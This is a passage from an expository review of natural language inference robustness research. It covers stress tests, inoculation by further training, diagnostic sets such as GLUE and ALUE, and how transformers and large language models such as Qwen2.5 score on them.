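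*Unreasonable Effectiveness of Rule-Based Heuristics in Solving Russian SuperGLUE Tasks* (2021) tests LiDiRus for cues that a hypothesis-only classifier would miss. These are three of its five rules:

| Rule | Answer | Examples covered | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences differ in length by more than ten tokens | Not entailment | 24.3% | 65.2% |
| Only one sentence contains a word such as "not", "never" or "and" | Not entailment | 29.3% | 66.3% |
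| Both sentences use exactly the same vocabulary | Entailment | 4% | 64.4% |

Despite the paper's title, these rules aren't very effective on LiDiRus. If the translation kept the original labels, answering "not entailment" every time would be right for about 58% of examples, so the rules for that answer gain only seven or eight points. The vocabulary rule gains more over its 42% baseline but covers only about 45 examples. These results are moderately good evidence that the precautions worked. But all these rules give the same answer when the premise and hypothesis are swapped, so they can't detect a cue such as the hypothesis being shorter than the premise.

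Surprisingly many examples have a length difference of more than ten tokens, given that the set was built from minimal edits. Some pairs may contain larger edits than the GLUE paper suggests, or the rule may count units smaller than whole words.

The Arabic benchmark ALUE has a diagnostic set of 1,147 pairs with categories similar to GLUE's. AL Jallad and colleagues reproduce eight of these pairs, and one label looks wrong. "I ate pizza with some friends" entails "I ate pizza", but the reverse is also labeled an entailment, even though the speaker may have eaten alone. Another pair in the sample, with "I ate pizza" as the premise and "I ate pizza with olives" as the hypothesis, is correctly labeled neutral.

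### A common standard for diagnostic sets

In their survey, AL Jallad and colleagues ask why diagnostic sets have no common standard comparable to the ISO standards in industry. They found that the sets differ in which phenomena they cover and what they call them. FraCaS has a top-level category for adjectives, while GLUE and ALUE put adjectives under predicate-argument structure. GLUE and ALUE have a category for world knowledge, while FraCaS leaves out examples that depend on it. The Chinese benchmark CLUE has nine broad categories with no subdivisions. The researchers propose that linguists oversee the construction of a single hierarchy for everyone to use.

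Mistakes in the survey illustrate the problem. Its table of example counts puts some Chinese examples under ellipsis, adjectives and verbs, which are not among the nine categories the survey lists for Chinese. The survey also describes upward monotone inference as inductive reasoning, but it is deductive, since "I have a cat" entails "I have a pet".

Shared names for phenomena would make it easier to find all the examples of each one and combine them into larger groups, which would help with the small numbers of examples in GLUE. Scores from different sets still wouldn't be comparable, because one team's double negations may be much harder than another's. To make them comparable, a standard would also have to cover how teams choose their sentences, how many examples each phenomenon needs and how many people independently check the labels.

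## Further training on a few stress-test examples

A model may score low on a stress test because its training data contains nothing like the test pairs, in which case more varied data should fix the problem. Or it may be unable to learn what the test requires from any reasonable amount of data, in which case it needs a different design. Both can apply to the same failure. To investigate, Liu and colleagues proposed training the finished model a little longer on a few stress-test examples and seeing whether it still fails.

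### Inoculation and its three outcomes

They call the method inoculation, because it exposes the model to a small dose of what harms it. For a model trained on MultiNLI, the procedure is:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs and on the stress test. The difference is the performance gap.
2. Continue training on a small number of stress-test pairs, up to 1,000. Stop once accuracy on ordinary development pairs has gone five passes through the data without improving.
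3. Measure both accuracies again, using stress-test pairs that the model has not trained on.

Liu and colleagues draw a different conclusion from each of three outcomes.

| Stress-test accuracy | MultiNLI accuracy | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to about the MultiNLI level | Holds | The original training data lacked variety, and the model can cope with the test |
| Barely changes | Holds | The model has a fundamental weakness |
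| May or may not rise | Falls | The stress test and MultiNLI conflict, for example in their label mix or their word cues |

They applied the method to ESIM and the decomposable attention model, using five of the six stress tests by Naik and colleagues.

| Stress test | ESIM | Decomposable attention | Effect on MultiNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 100 examples close over 90% of the gap | Gap closes quickly | Little or none |
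| Negation | 100 examples close over 90% of the gap | Gap closes quickly | Little or none |
| Spelling errors | Little improvement | Little improvement | Little or none |
| Length mismatch | Little improvement | Little improvement | Little or none |
| Numerical reasoning | 100 examples close the gap | 750 examples close the gap | Substantial loss |

One hundred examples amount to less than 0.03% of MultiNLI's training data. Liu and colleagues conclude that the word-overlap and negation tests were hard because of an easily filled gap in that data, and that the tests reveal little about whether the models can capture meaning. The models' task was also easy, because the additional examples were MultiNLI training pairs with the tautology attached. The models had already trained on these pairs without it and only had to learn to keep the same answer when it appeared.

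The numerical result is less impressive than it looks because three surface rules label 82% of that test. A model that learns these rules will do well on the test and badly on MultiNLI, where "more than" in the hypothesis doesn't indicate a neutral label. Liu and colleagues had to split this test at random, so some evaluation pairs came from the same sentences as the training pairs. With 100 training pairs, this overlap affects at most about 200 of the 6,596 evaluation pairs, too few to explain the result.

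The size of the loss on MultiNLI is less certain. For each number of examples, Liu and colleagues tried several learning rates, which control how strongly each example changes the model, and reported the one with the best stress-test score. This choice favours closing the gap regardless of accuracy on MultiNLI, and a lower rate might have preserved more of that accuracy.

Inoculation can't be informative about the antonym test, because every pair in the test is a contradiction. A model that learned to always answer "contradiction" would close the gap but do badly on MultiNLI, which would look like a conflict between the two datasets.

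### When further training doesn't help

The diagnosis of a fundamental weakness is doubtful for both tests that led to it. On length mismatch, ESIM's gap stayed open, but it was only 2.5 points to begin with, which is small for a weakness called fundamental.

Spelling errors cause larger losses in performance. A model built on whole-word vectors doesn't receive a word's letters as input, and further training can't supply them. To test whether this was the only cause, Liu and colleagues built a version of ESIM with an additional network that processes each word's characters. It improved no more than the other models, and they infer that the weakness isn't only due to how ESIM represents words.

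Alternatively, 1,000 examples may have been too few. The word-overlap examples all repeat the same four words, while the spelling examples contain many misspellings of many different words. Learning how misspelled words relate to correct ones could easily take much more training. The experiment can't show whether the model is unable to learn this or had too little training.

A later experiment with emoji distinguishes more clearly between missing information and unfamiliar input. In *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, Aluguvelly (2026) replaced words in SNLI pairs with emoji and tested two pretrained transformers, ELECTRA-small and RoBERTa-large. ELECTRA converts every emoji to the same "unknown" symbol, so a dog emoji and a bicycle emoji become identical input. RoBERTa splits each emoji into pieces of the emoji's byte encoding, which keeps different emoji distinct.

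| Model | Ordinary SNLI pairs | Emoji pairs | Emoji pairs after training on altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small | 89.07% | 80.93% | 84.67% |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.12% | 85.12% | 92.74% |

Both models lost about eight points. Training on altered examples recovered nearly all of the loss for RoBERTa but less than half for ELECTRA. Converting the emoji back to words brought ELECTRA to 88.71% without retraining. RoBERTa-large is about 25 times the size of ELECTRA-small, which may also have helped it learn. But the success of the conversion is good evidence that ELECTRA's main problem was the lost information.

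### A different tautology

Naik and colleagues had already tried training on their negation test, with far more examples and a different conclusion. For every pair in MultiNLI's training data, they added a copy with "and false is not true" at the end of the hypothesis, and then retrained the BiLSTM baseline and Nie and Bansal's encoder on the doubled data. They evaluated both models on the negation test and on a new version of it with the phrase "green is not red". These are the matched scores:

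| Model | Training data | MultiNLI | "False is not true" | "Green is not red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM baseline | MultiNLI | 70.2% | 51.4% | Not reported |
| | MultiNLI + altered copies | 70.2% | 68.9% | 49.0% |
| Nie and Bansal | MultiNLI | 74.2% | 39.5% | Not reported |
| | MultiNLI + altered copies | 66.6% | 49.3% | 49.9% |

After retraining, adding "false is not true" lowers the BiLSTM's score by only 1.3 points, down from 18.8, with no loss on MultiNLI (first two score columns). By the criteria of Liu and colleagues, the original failure therefore came from a lack of variety in the training data. But adding "green is not red" still lowers the retrained model's score by 21.2 points. The model evidently learned to ignore "false is not true" without learning that a clause which is always true has no effect on the answer.

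Without the original BiLSTM's score on "green is not red", we can't rule out that training helped a little. It can't have helped much unless the new phrase lowers scores unusually far, because the original model scored 51.4% and 57.0% with the other two tautologies added to the hypothesis. The new phrase might lower scores somewhat more than those did, since colour words often matter in real sentence pairs and "true" and "false" seldom do.

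The results for Nie and Bansal's encoder are harder to interpret. Naik and colleagues write that its performance degraded across all the tests, but its score on the phrase used in training rose by almost ten points. Its MultiNLI score fell by 7.6 points, which is odd because the training data still contained every original pair. A badly chosen training setting could produce such a fall, so this one encoder is weak evidence that stronger models benefit less. It did not become robust, since adding either phrase still lowers its score by about 17 points.

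A model that closes the gap may therefore have learned to discount irrelevant clauses, or only to skip a particular string of words at the end of the hypothesis. Liu and colleagues didn't test their inoculated models on other phrases, so we can't tell from their experiment which of these the models learned. MultiNLI does lack the phrase, as they say, but it also lacks most other irrelevant phrases, and no corpus could contain them all.

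The reading-comprehension test by Jia and Liang had the same problem, because models trained on it learned to ignore the last sentence of each paragraph. Liu and colleagues further trained a reading system called BiDAF on 400 of these examples. This closed about 60% of the gap between its scores on the test and on ordinary questions, but lowered its score by 7% on ordinary questions, where the last sentence sometimes contains the answer.

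### New verbs, longer sentences and other numbers

One can test what a model has learned from inoculation by changing a single property of the examples between training and testing. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) did this with BERT on two phenomena from the GLUE diagnostic set, dative alternation ("I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him") and number comparison. They turned about thirty MultiNLI premises per phenomenon into templates, and crowd workers filled the gaps with new phrases.

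The number pairs are better designed than those in the 2018 stress test, because "more than" and "less than" can appear in either sentence with any label. For example, "My marriage lasted more than 7 years" entails "more than 2 years", contradicts "less than 5 years" and is neutral towards "8 years".

Before further training, BERT scored 84.7% on MultiNLI but 50.8% on dative alternation and 39.8% on numbers. It labelled nearly all the dative examples "entailment". Further training fixed both failures. With 4,000 dative examples, accuracy on contradictions rose from about zero to 90%, while MultiNLI accuracy fell by about 2%. Numbers required at least 10,000 examples, and MultiNLI accuracy fell by up to 6.5%. The test pairs came from different templates than the training pairs, so BERT hadn't just memorised sentences. In inoculation as Liu and colleagues practised it, the analysis would have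 ended here, with the failures attributed to the training data.

Rozen and colleagues then varied one property at a time:

| Phenomenon | What differed between training and testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dative alternation | The main verb | Little loss |
| Dative alternation | Training on simple sentences, testing on complex ones | Clearly worse than training on complex ones |
| Numbers | Sentence complexity | A difference of at most 3.2% after 3,000 examples |
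| Numbers | Training on 30–49, testing on 60–79 or 200–299 | Below 70% even after 20,000 examples |

The last result is the most damaging. There are only 190 pairs of numbers between 30 and 49, so each would appear about a hundred times in 20,000 examples. BERT could memorize the answer for each pair without learning to compare numbers, and Rozen and colleagues suspect that it mostly did. They conclude that the model has an inherent weakness, whereas ordinary inoculation would have supported the opposite conclusion.

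Their own results suggest a less extreme reading, in which BERT learned something more general than a list of pairs. When training and test numbers both came from the range 2–999, BERT was nearly perfect after 100,000 examples. That range contains almost 500,000 pairs, so if the program drew numbers fairly evenly, BERT could have seen at most about a fifth of them. It may have learned an order for the individual numbers it had practised on, but an order for 30 to 49 would not help with 60 to 79. BERT's failure after practice on only twenty numbers also doesn't show that it couldn't learn to compare unfamiliar ones from more varied examples.

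### Does more variety help?

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) reports a similar experiment with HANS, a set of template sentences that test whether models rely on misleading shortcuts such as word overlap. For example, "The lawyer saw the actor" doesn't entail "The actor saw the lawyer". Adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to MultiNLI's training data greatly improved the models' scores on HANS. The models could have memorised its thirty sentence types, but BERT also improved on Dasgupta and colleagues' set of comparisons, which it had not trained on. It improved greatly on short sentences and modestly on long ones. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) interprets this difference as a sign that BERT had fitted superficial properties of HANS, including sentence length, and proposes training on more diverse sentences from a real corpus instead.

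Recent work often repeats the original design's weakness of training and testing on the same additions. Besides emoji, Aluguvelly tested slang fillers such as "deadass" (seriously) and "no cap" (no lie). Adding one to the hypothesis lowered ELECTRA's SNLI score from 89.07% to 80.19%, and training on altered examples raised it to 89.44%. But the training and test examples used the same nine fillers, so a new filler might still cause errors. The fillers also pushed ELECTRA towards "contradiction", whereas the 2018 tautologies mostly pushed sentence encoders towards "neutral". If different additions cause different errors, training on one may well not fix the errors caused by another.

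Another of Aluguvelly's results looks wrong. A filter reportedly removed every filler, which should have restored the original sentences and their score of about 89%, but the score reached only 82.36%.

*Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (Lin, 2025) provides evidence that this training transfers to new examples. A language model rewrote SNLI hypotheses with small edits that change the correct label, and Lin added 3,000 of these pairs to ELECTRA-small's training data. Accuracy on those 3,000 pairs rose from 83.2% to 90.6%, but ELECTRA-small had trained on them. On a second set of edited pairs, accuracy rose from 85.0% to 87.9%. Training corrected about 141 answers in the second set and introduced about 52 errors, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The same language model wrote both sets, so the second may not be very different from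 the first.

Transfer was much weaker when the new sentences looked like the training examples but were different constructions. Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025) trained two language models on template sentences for eight English constructions in *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning*. In "She hammered the metal flat", the hammering makes the metal flat. "A famous emperor buried scholars alive" has the same sequence of noun, verb, noun and adjective, but the burying doesn't make the scholars alive.

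| Model | Hand-made test of the constructions | Test with the same syntax but different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% → 66% | 33% → 39% |
| Mistral-8B | 49% → 63% | 36% → 37% |

The models improved on the constructions in the further training examples but stayed close to chance on the second test, so they learned little about when those constructions don't apply.

Broader training mixtures have also produced uneven gains. In *How to Improve the Robustness of Closed-Source Models on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 SNLI examples, replacing some of them with other material. Adding examples about which the model was uncertain raised its average on difficult outside test sets by 1.45 points. Adding short, simple pairs written by a language model raised its average on easier sets by 3.7 points but lowered its average on the difficult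 sets by 0.8. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same kind of simple pairs raised the difficult average by almost four points.

*Learning What to Fail On* (2026) reports larger gains from a system that keeps choosing new kinds of adversarial examples and penalises any loss on ordinary pairs. RoBERTa-base rose from 75.04% to 80.95% on ANLI, a set that people wrote to fool models, and from 54.67% to 71.99% on MultiNLI. The MultiNLI gain is less impressive because RoBERTa usually reaches about 86% there with ordinary training. The ANLI gain is more relevant to robustness.

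A gain on one outside test set also doesn't reliably predict gains on others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, on small samples of SNLI or MultiNLI and repeatedly tested them on seven other datasets during training. They then subtracted the part of each score that in-distribution accuracy could predict. For some pairs of datasets, the remaining scores were positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another.

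## The same tests on pretrained transformers and large language models

Pretrained transformers overcame some of the 2018 failures and hardly improved on others. By 2020 they scored above the human estimate on Breaking NLI, and their scores barely fell when twenty words were added to the premise. But the best of them still lost 18 to 26 points when "and true is true" was added once to the end of the hypothesis. Much less is known about large language models. The clearest direct test used the GLUE diagnostic set, on models that are small by 2026 standards.

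### Three transformers on the stress tests

Aspillaga and colleagues trained the large versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa on MultiNLI and ran them on the stress-test files that Naik and colleagues released. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but more pretraining data and better-tuned settings. XLNet learns to predict the words of a text in varying orders. For comparison, the paper includes Nie and Bansal's encoder and the plain BiLSTM, with the same scores as in 2018. The table gives matched scores, except for the numerical test, which has only one version.

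| Model | MultiNLI | Word overlap | Negation | Length mismatch | Spelling | Antonyms | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 90.0% | 64.3% | 59.0% | 87.5% | 85.3% | 63.9% | 64.9% |
| XLNet | 89.2% | 71.0% | 60.0% | 87.2% | 83.5% | 74.7% | 63.9% |
| BERT | 86.0% | 61.2% | 57.3% | 83.7% | 79.5% | 64.6% | 56.8% |
| Nie and Bansal | 74.2% | 47.2% | 39.5% | 48.2% | 51.1% | 15.1% | 21.2% |
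| BiLSTM baseline | 70.2% | 57.0% | 51.4% | 49.7% | 65.0% | 13.2% | 31.3% |

The transformers' mismatched scores are 2 to 5 points lower on word overlap and antonyms and within a point on the other tests.

Aspillaga and colleagues conclude that transformers are more robust than the older models but still fragile. They are more robust to long premises, antonyms and numbers, but this is doubtful for the two tests that add a tautology to the hypothesis. The transformers lose 18 to 26 points on word overlap and 29 to 31 on negation, while the BiLSTM baseline loses 13 and 19. The transformers still score higher on these tests because they score higher on ordinary pairs to begin with. BERT leads the BiLSTM by 16 points on ordinary pairs but by only 4 on word overlap.

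The transformers lose 5 to 7 points on spelling errors, about as many as the BiLSTM baseline. Aspillaga and colleagues also ran a harsher test on the question-answering dataset SQuAD, altering every word of each paragraph. RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer to 85.8% of the questions on clean text, 46.1% with swapped letters and 30.4% with keyboard errors.

They also repeated Jia and Liang's experiment, which adds one misleading sentence to each paragraph. RoBERTa lost 15.5 points, and Match-LSTM, an older model, lost 30.8. RoBERTa is less sensitive on this test, which makes its large losses on the tautologies more surprising.

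### How transformers react to a tautology

The error analysis in the same paper suggests that BERT and XLNet mostly stop answering "entailment" when the tautology appears. For entailments predicted as neutral, Aspillaga and colleagues report rates of 83% for BERT and 61% for XLNet on the word-overlap test, and 93% and 91% on the negation test, but they don't say what these are percentages of. They can't all be shares of the errors. BERT gets 42.7% of the negation pairs wrong, and 93% of that is about 40 of every 100 pairs, which is more than the number with any single label in the data.

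The figures are consistent with being shares of the entailed pairs, which make up about 35 of every 100 pairs. On the word overlap test, BERT would then get 29 entailed pairs wrong, plus 9 of the other 65 at its usual error rate of 14%. That makes 38 errors, close to the 39 it made. The same calculation for XLNet gives just under 29 errors, and it made 29. So both models seem to handle neutral and contradictory pairs about as well as usual, with nearly all the extra errors on entailed pairs.

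RoBERTa reportedly did the opposite, predicting "entailment" for 89% and 85% of neutral pairs. The two models also showed opposite patterns on the numerical test, where XLNet was right on 90% of the entailed pairs and RoBERTa on 89% of the neutral ones, although their overall scores are a point apart. Both differences would disappear if someone had swapped the names of the two labels when analysing RoBERTa's output, which would not affect its accuracy. This is a guess, but it seems more likely than two such similar models learning opposite reactions to the same four words.

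In a variation on the word-overlap test, Aspillaga and colleagues added "and true is true" one to five times to either the premise or the hypothesis and ran XLNet on the results. Additions to the premise made no difference. Adding the phrase once to the hypothesis lowered accuracy by about 20%, but accuracy rose again with further repetitions and had almost returned to its original level at five.

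Neither low overlap nor length can explain this, because each repetition lowers the overlap and makes the hypothesis longer, so a model that relied on either cue should do worse each time. Naik and colleagues' explanation for sentence encoders therefore doesn't carry over to XLNet. Perhaps a single added clause looks more like another claim that the premise doesn't support than five copies do, since the repetition resembles noise.

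Changing the tautology from "true is true" to "false is not true" lowers BERT's score by another 4 points, RoBERTa's by 5 and XLNet's by 11.

Aspillaga and colleagues also deleted the premises from the MultiNLI development set, to see whether the transformers could still guess the labels from the hypothesis. The three transformers scored between 35.2% and 35.5% on the matched set, about the same as always guessing the most common label, while Nie and Bansal's encoder scored 45.2%. They take this as evidence that transformers don't exploit the crowd workers' writing habits. That inference is weak, because a model that gives one fixed answer whenever the premise is missing would get the same score, and could still rely on words like "never" when a premise is present.

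### ESIM as a fairer baseline

The older models in that comparison are sentence encoders, while the transformers compare the sentences word by word and are also pretrained. ESIM compares the sentences word by word but lacks the pretraining. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained ESIM and six transformers on SNLI and MultiNLI together. Because some of these scores vary a lot between training runs, they trained each model ten times and reported the averages.

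| Model | MultiNLI | Word overlap | Negation | Length mismatch | Spelling | Antonyms | Numbers | Breaking NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 77.4% | 58.0% | 51.6% | 74.2% | 69.3% | 53.2% | 21.0% | 78.5% |
| BERT-base | 84.7% | 59.6% | 55.4% | 81.8% | 76.9% | 65.0% | 39.0% | 95.5% |
| BERT-large | 86.6% | 64.5% | 62.3% | 84.2% | 79.3% | 72.3% | 49.6% | 95.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.6% | 63.4% | 57.4% | 85.1% | 82.0% | 73.8% | 52.8% | 97.0% |
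| RoBERTa-large | 90.0% | 63.1% | 60.0% | 87.7% | 85.7% | 79.0% | 61.3% | 97.5% |
| XLNet-base | 86.8% | 63.7% | 57.2% | 84.4% | 80.3% | 75.7% | 40.3% | 96.0% |
| XLNet-large | 89.5% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 87.3% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 62.1% | 97.6% |

The progress on long premises did not come from pretraining. ESIM loses only 3 points on that test, similar to its loss in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and the pretrained transformers lose about the same.

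On the word overlap test, BERT-base is less than 2 points ahead of ESIM, though it leads by 7 on MultiNLI. Going from the base to the large version adds 5 points for BERT and 4 for XLNet, but nothing for RoBERTa. People agreed with the gold label on 91% of these pairs, so the models are still more than 20 points behind.

The gains on antonyms and numbers are much larger and do seem to come from pretraining. XLNet-large scores 31 points higher than ESIM on antonyms and 41 points higher on numbers.

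Averaging the tests hides these differences. Chien and Kalita averaged all their categories and got 68.4% for ESIM, 74.3% for BERT-base and 77.2% for BERT-large. They found that all their models had much the same relative strengths, and judged that the suite wasn't targeted well enough to give interesting insight. The separate scores look more informative than that judgment suggests, since two years of progress raised the score on one test by 41 points and on another by 10.

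### Antonyms and numbers

XLNet-large scored 84.3% on antonyms, which is near the test's practical ceiling. Annotators accepted the contradiction label for 86% of a sample, so a careful reader who rejected the faulty labels would score about 86%.

Breaking NLI helps to rule out that XLNet-large just answers "contradiction" whenever a single word changes, because the entailment pairs in the dataset also differ by only one word or short phrase. The model gets about 199 of the 8,193 pairs wrong. Even if all of those errors were on entailment pairs, it would still be right on about 80% of the 982 entailment pairs, while a model that treated every replacement as a contradiction would get all of them wrong. The antonym score therefore reflects some knowledge of what the words mean.

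In 2019, at least, BERT's knowledge of antonyms had gaps. Li and colleagues paired BERT with other models on the antonym test and counted an example as correct if either model got it right. BERT alone scored 56.1%. Adding KIM, which has access to WordNet, raised the score to 65.2%, while adding ESIM, which does not, raised it to 61.6%. WordNet therefore supplied some antonyms that BERT had missed, but most of KIM's gain could have come simply from combining two different models.

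The numerical scores need more caution, since three surface rules reach 82% on that test. In the study by Aspillaga and colleagues, XLNet scored 63.9% overall, with 90% on entailments and an average of about 51% on the other two labels. These scores are not consistent with reliable comparison of quantities, and Aspillaga and colleagues conclude that these models have serious difficulties with numbers.

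Zhou and colleagues' results help show whether the numerical test has its premises and hypotheses swapped. They tested their models on the stress-test release and separately on the synthetic part of EQUATE, whose 8,318 pairs are exactly the 7,596 of the numerical test plus the 722 arithmetic problems. The copy of EQUATE on Hugging Face seems to have the sentences in the right order. Every model's two scores are within 3 points of each other, such as 21.0% and 22.9% for ESIM, which would be unlikely if only one of the files had the sentences swapped. The release that Zhou and colleagues used was therefore probably in the right order, and the swap more likely arose in how Liu and colleagues processed or described the data. However, someone may have corrected the release by 2020.

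### Breaking NLI above the human estimate

Chien and Kalita's BERT-large, trained on MultiNLI but not SNLI, scored 94.2%, matching the human estimate of 94.1%. They also tested MT-DNN, a version of BERT with additional training on all nine GLUE tasks, which scored 92.9% in the base size and 94.8% in the large. All six transformers in the table above exceed the human estimate when trained on both MultiNLI and SNLI.

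Always answering "contradiction" scores 87%, so a score in the low nineties doesn't show that a model reliably recognizes entailments. BERT-base, at 92.2%, could have missed nearly two-thirds of them. XLNet-large, at 97.6%, cannot have missed that many, and it must have found at least 97% of the contradictions.

These results don't mean that the models are better than people at word meaning, because the gold labels are crowd workers' majority votes, and a model trained on half a million SNLI pairs was trained to predict such votes. But the models no longer show the failure that Glockner and colleagues documented, in which ESIM missed a third of these pairs. *Knowledge Enhanced Attention for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2019) reports that feeding lexical knowledge into BERT's attention still improved its robustness on an adversarial version of SNLI, and that the resulting model reached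 human-level accuracy.

Chien and Kalita inferred from the small difference between base and large models that word meaning is a fairly basic skill that doesn't need many layers. This fits Breaking NLI, which uses common words. But on the antonym stress test, which includes words like "undependableness" and "nonpayment", the large models beat the base models by 5 to 9 points, so size does seem to help with rare words.

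### Qwen2.5 on the GLUE diagnostic set

Progress on the GLUE diagnostic set was slower. On the two-label version that SuperGLUE uses, BERT with extra training on MultiNLI reached a correlation of 38, compared with 77 for crowd workers.

The most useful recent results are for Qwen2.5, a family of open large language models. In *Pushing the boundary on Natural Language Inference* (2025), Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues gave each model the premise and hypothesis, asked whether the hypothesis was "a contradiction, entailment, or neutral", and told it to think step by step before answering. The prompt contained no examples and no definitions of the three labels.

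They then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, using a method called GRPO. It works roughly like this:

1. For one sentence pair, the model writes a group of answers, each with its own reasoning.
2. Each answer *i* gets a reward *r*<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1, based on its final label and its format.
3. The method subtracts the group's mean reward μ, which gives each answer an advantage *A*<sub>i</sub> = *r*<sub>i</sub> − μ.
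4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

If every answer in the group is right, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. The team therefore trained only on pairs that the 7-billion-parameter model had got wrong. These came from ANLI, the set that people wrote to fool models, so the training used no diagnostic examples.

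The table gives plain accuracy by category. "Compressed" models store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. RoBERTa-large is a baseline from earlier work.

| Model | Lexical semantics | Structure | Logic | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "entailment" | 41.8% | 49.3% | 35.4% | 41.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | 66.5% | 69.9% | 58.7% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.1% | 75.0% | 73.6% | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, compressed | 71.0% | 77.2% | 72.0% | 68.3% |
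| Qwen2.5-14B, compressed | 72.6% | 72.8% | 70.1% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, compressed | 75.5% | 74.5% | 73.6% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, compressed, after GRPO | 80.3% | 77.7% | 78.6% | 76.1% |

Weighted by category size, average accuracy is about 63% for RoBERTa-large, 74% for the 32B model before GRPO and 78% after it. The paper doesn't report R3, but if the models predicted each of the three labels about as often as it appears in the gold data, these averages correspond to R3 scores of roughly 43, 59 and 66. The best baseline in the GLUE paper scored 28 and the human researchers 80, so even a model that fits on a single graphics card had closed most of the original gap.

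Size alone made little difference. Among the compressed models, the one with 32 billion parameters averages only about a point more than the one with 7 billion, a gap that could be due to chance on 1,104 examples. The further training helped the larger models more. By the same weighting, it raised the 32B model's average by nearly 5 points and the 14B model's by about 2, but lowered the 7B model's by about 1.

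Miralles-González and colleagues also tried to replicate an earlier method that trained models to explain their answers and had reportedly achieved better results on several difficult sets. They got much lower scores, and the original code wasn't available.

Comparable results are hard to find for the leading models of 2026 on any of the 2018 sets, and for large language models of any size on the six stress tests and Breaking NLI. The closest results on numbers come from the replacement test by Mahendra and colleagues, which covered only fairly small models.

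### Wider studies of large language models

*Lost in Inference* tests six models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families on SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS, ANLI and αNLI. In αNLI, a model picks the more plausible of two explanations for a pair of observations. The models have between 7 and 405 billion parameters, and all are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The answer options are lettered, and a model's answer is the letter to which it gives the highest probability.

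With no examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on every set except αNLI. Adding one example improved their results greatly, and the benefit levelled off at around ten examples. The best models reached 80–90% on some sets but stayed below 70% on ANLI.

The study also examined 40 of the MultiNLI pairs that the largest Llama model got wrong, and found some room for interpretation in all of them. In one, the premise says that you could annex Cuba but "they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis calls annexing Cuba a great idea. The gold label is "contradiction", but the model answered "neutral", as did 31 of 100 people. Benchmark errors by a model at this level often reflect disagreement about the label. The same could be true of the more doubtful stress-test pairs, though nobody examined those.

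*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a method closer to that of the stress tests, though its tasks are less similar. It makes small, controlled changes to existing test examples, including changes to spelling, capitalization, passives, negation and dialect. GPT-4o wrote the changes and people checked them. The six tasks include sentiment analysis, mathematical word problems and detecting contradictions in dialogue, but not three-way NLI. The models tested range from BERT to GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1.

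Their measure differs from a drop in accuracy. For *N* examples, let *o*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the model gets the original example right and 0 otherwise, and let *m*<sub>i</sub> be the same for the changed version. The score is then

*U* = (100/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> |*m*<sub>i</sub> − *o*<sub>i</sub>|.

If a change turns 10 out of 100 answers from right to wrong and another 10 from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same but *U* is 20. Otmakhova and colleagues count the corrected answers because they also show that the wording affected the answer. A high *U* therefore isn't always bad. When the task was finding names in text, replacing familiar names with ones from less-represented regions mostly made the models more accurate.

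Large language models were more robust than BERT and its contemporaries but still sensitive to many of the changes. Negation hurt performance more than letter errors did. Larger models were more robust than smaller ones only to surface changes, and models trained to reason were less robust than ordinary ones on some tasks.

The negation tests in *FLUKE* and the 2018 work are almost opposites, although models in both mostly coped with spelling errors and struggled with negation. The 2018 test adds "false is not true", which leaves the meaning alone, so a model fails if it changes its answer. *FLUKE* changes "They were afraid of the robots" to "They were seldom afraid of the robots", and the right answer may change with it. A model could be good at one test and bad at the other. Smaller differences in *U* are also uncertain, because there are around 100 examples for each change and task.

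In *Assessing Logical Coherence of LLMs via Fine-Grained NLI*, Larraya, Altuna and colleagues (2026) reversed pairs of short phrases and found that several kinds of transformer often gave inconsistent answers, which suggests that models still have trouble with the direction of an inference. The GLUE diagnostic set labels each pair in both directions, so it would allow a similar check, but the published scores treat the two directions as separate examples.

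### Why old and new scores are hard to compare

Researchers fine-tuned the first pretrained transformers on MultiNLI or SNLI before testing them. A large language model usually gets only a prompt, and its score depends on how it interprets the labels.

The convention that both sentences describe the same event could strongly affect scores. A model with perfect knowledge of word meanings that didn't apply this convention would answer "neutral" for nearly all of Breaking NLI's 7,164 contradictions. It would score about 13% on that test and close to zero on the antonym test. Explaining the convention in one sentence of the prompt might raise both scores above 80%, with no change in the model's knowledge of word meanings.

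There is a hint of this in the Qwen2.5 results. Training on ANLI raised the compressed 7B model's score by 9.7 points on SNLI but by only 2.9 on MultiNLI. SNLI's labels for photo captions depend heavily on the same-event rule, so the model may have learned a labelling habit as well as better inference. Miralles-González and colleagues instead attribute the older models' lead on SNLI and MultiNLI to misleading word cues that those models pick up in training. Running one model with and without the convention in its prompt would help separate the two explanations. Scoring "neutral" and "contradiction" as one label, as SuperGLUE does, avoids the problem but hides whether the model can tell them apart.

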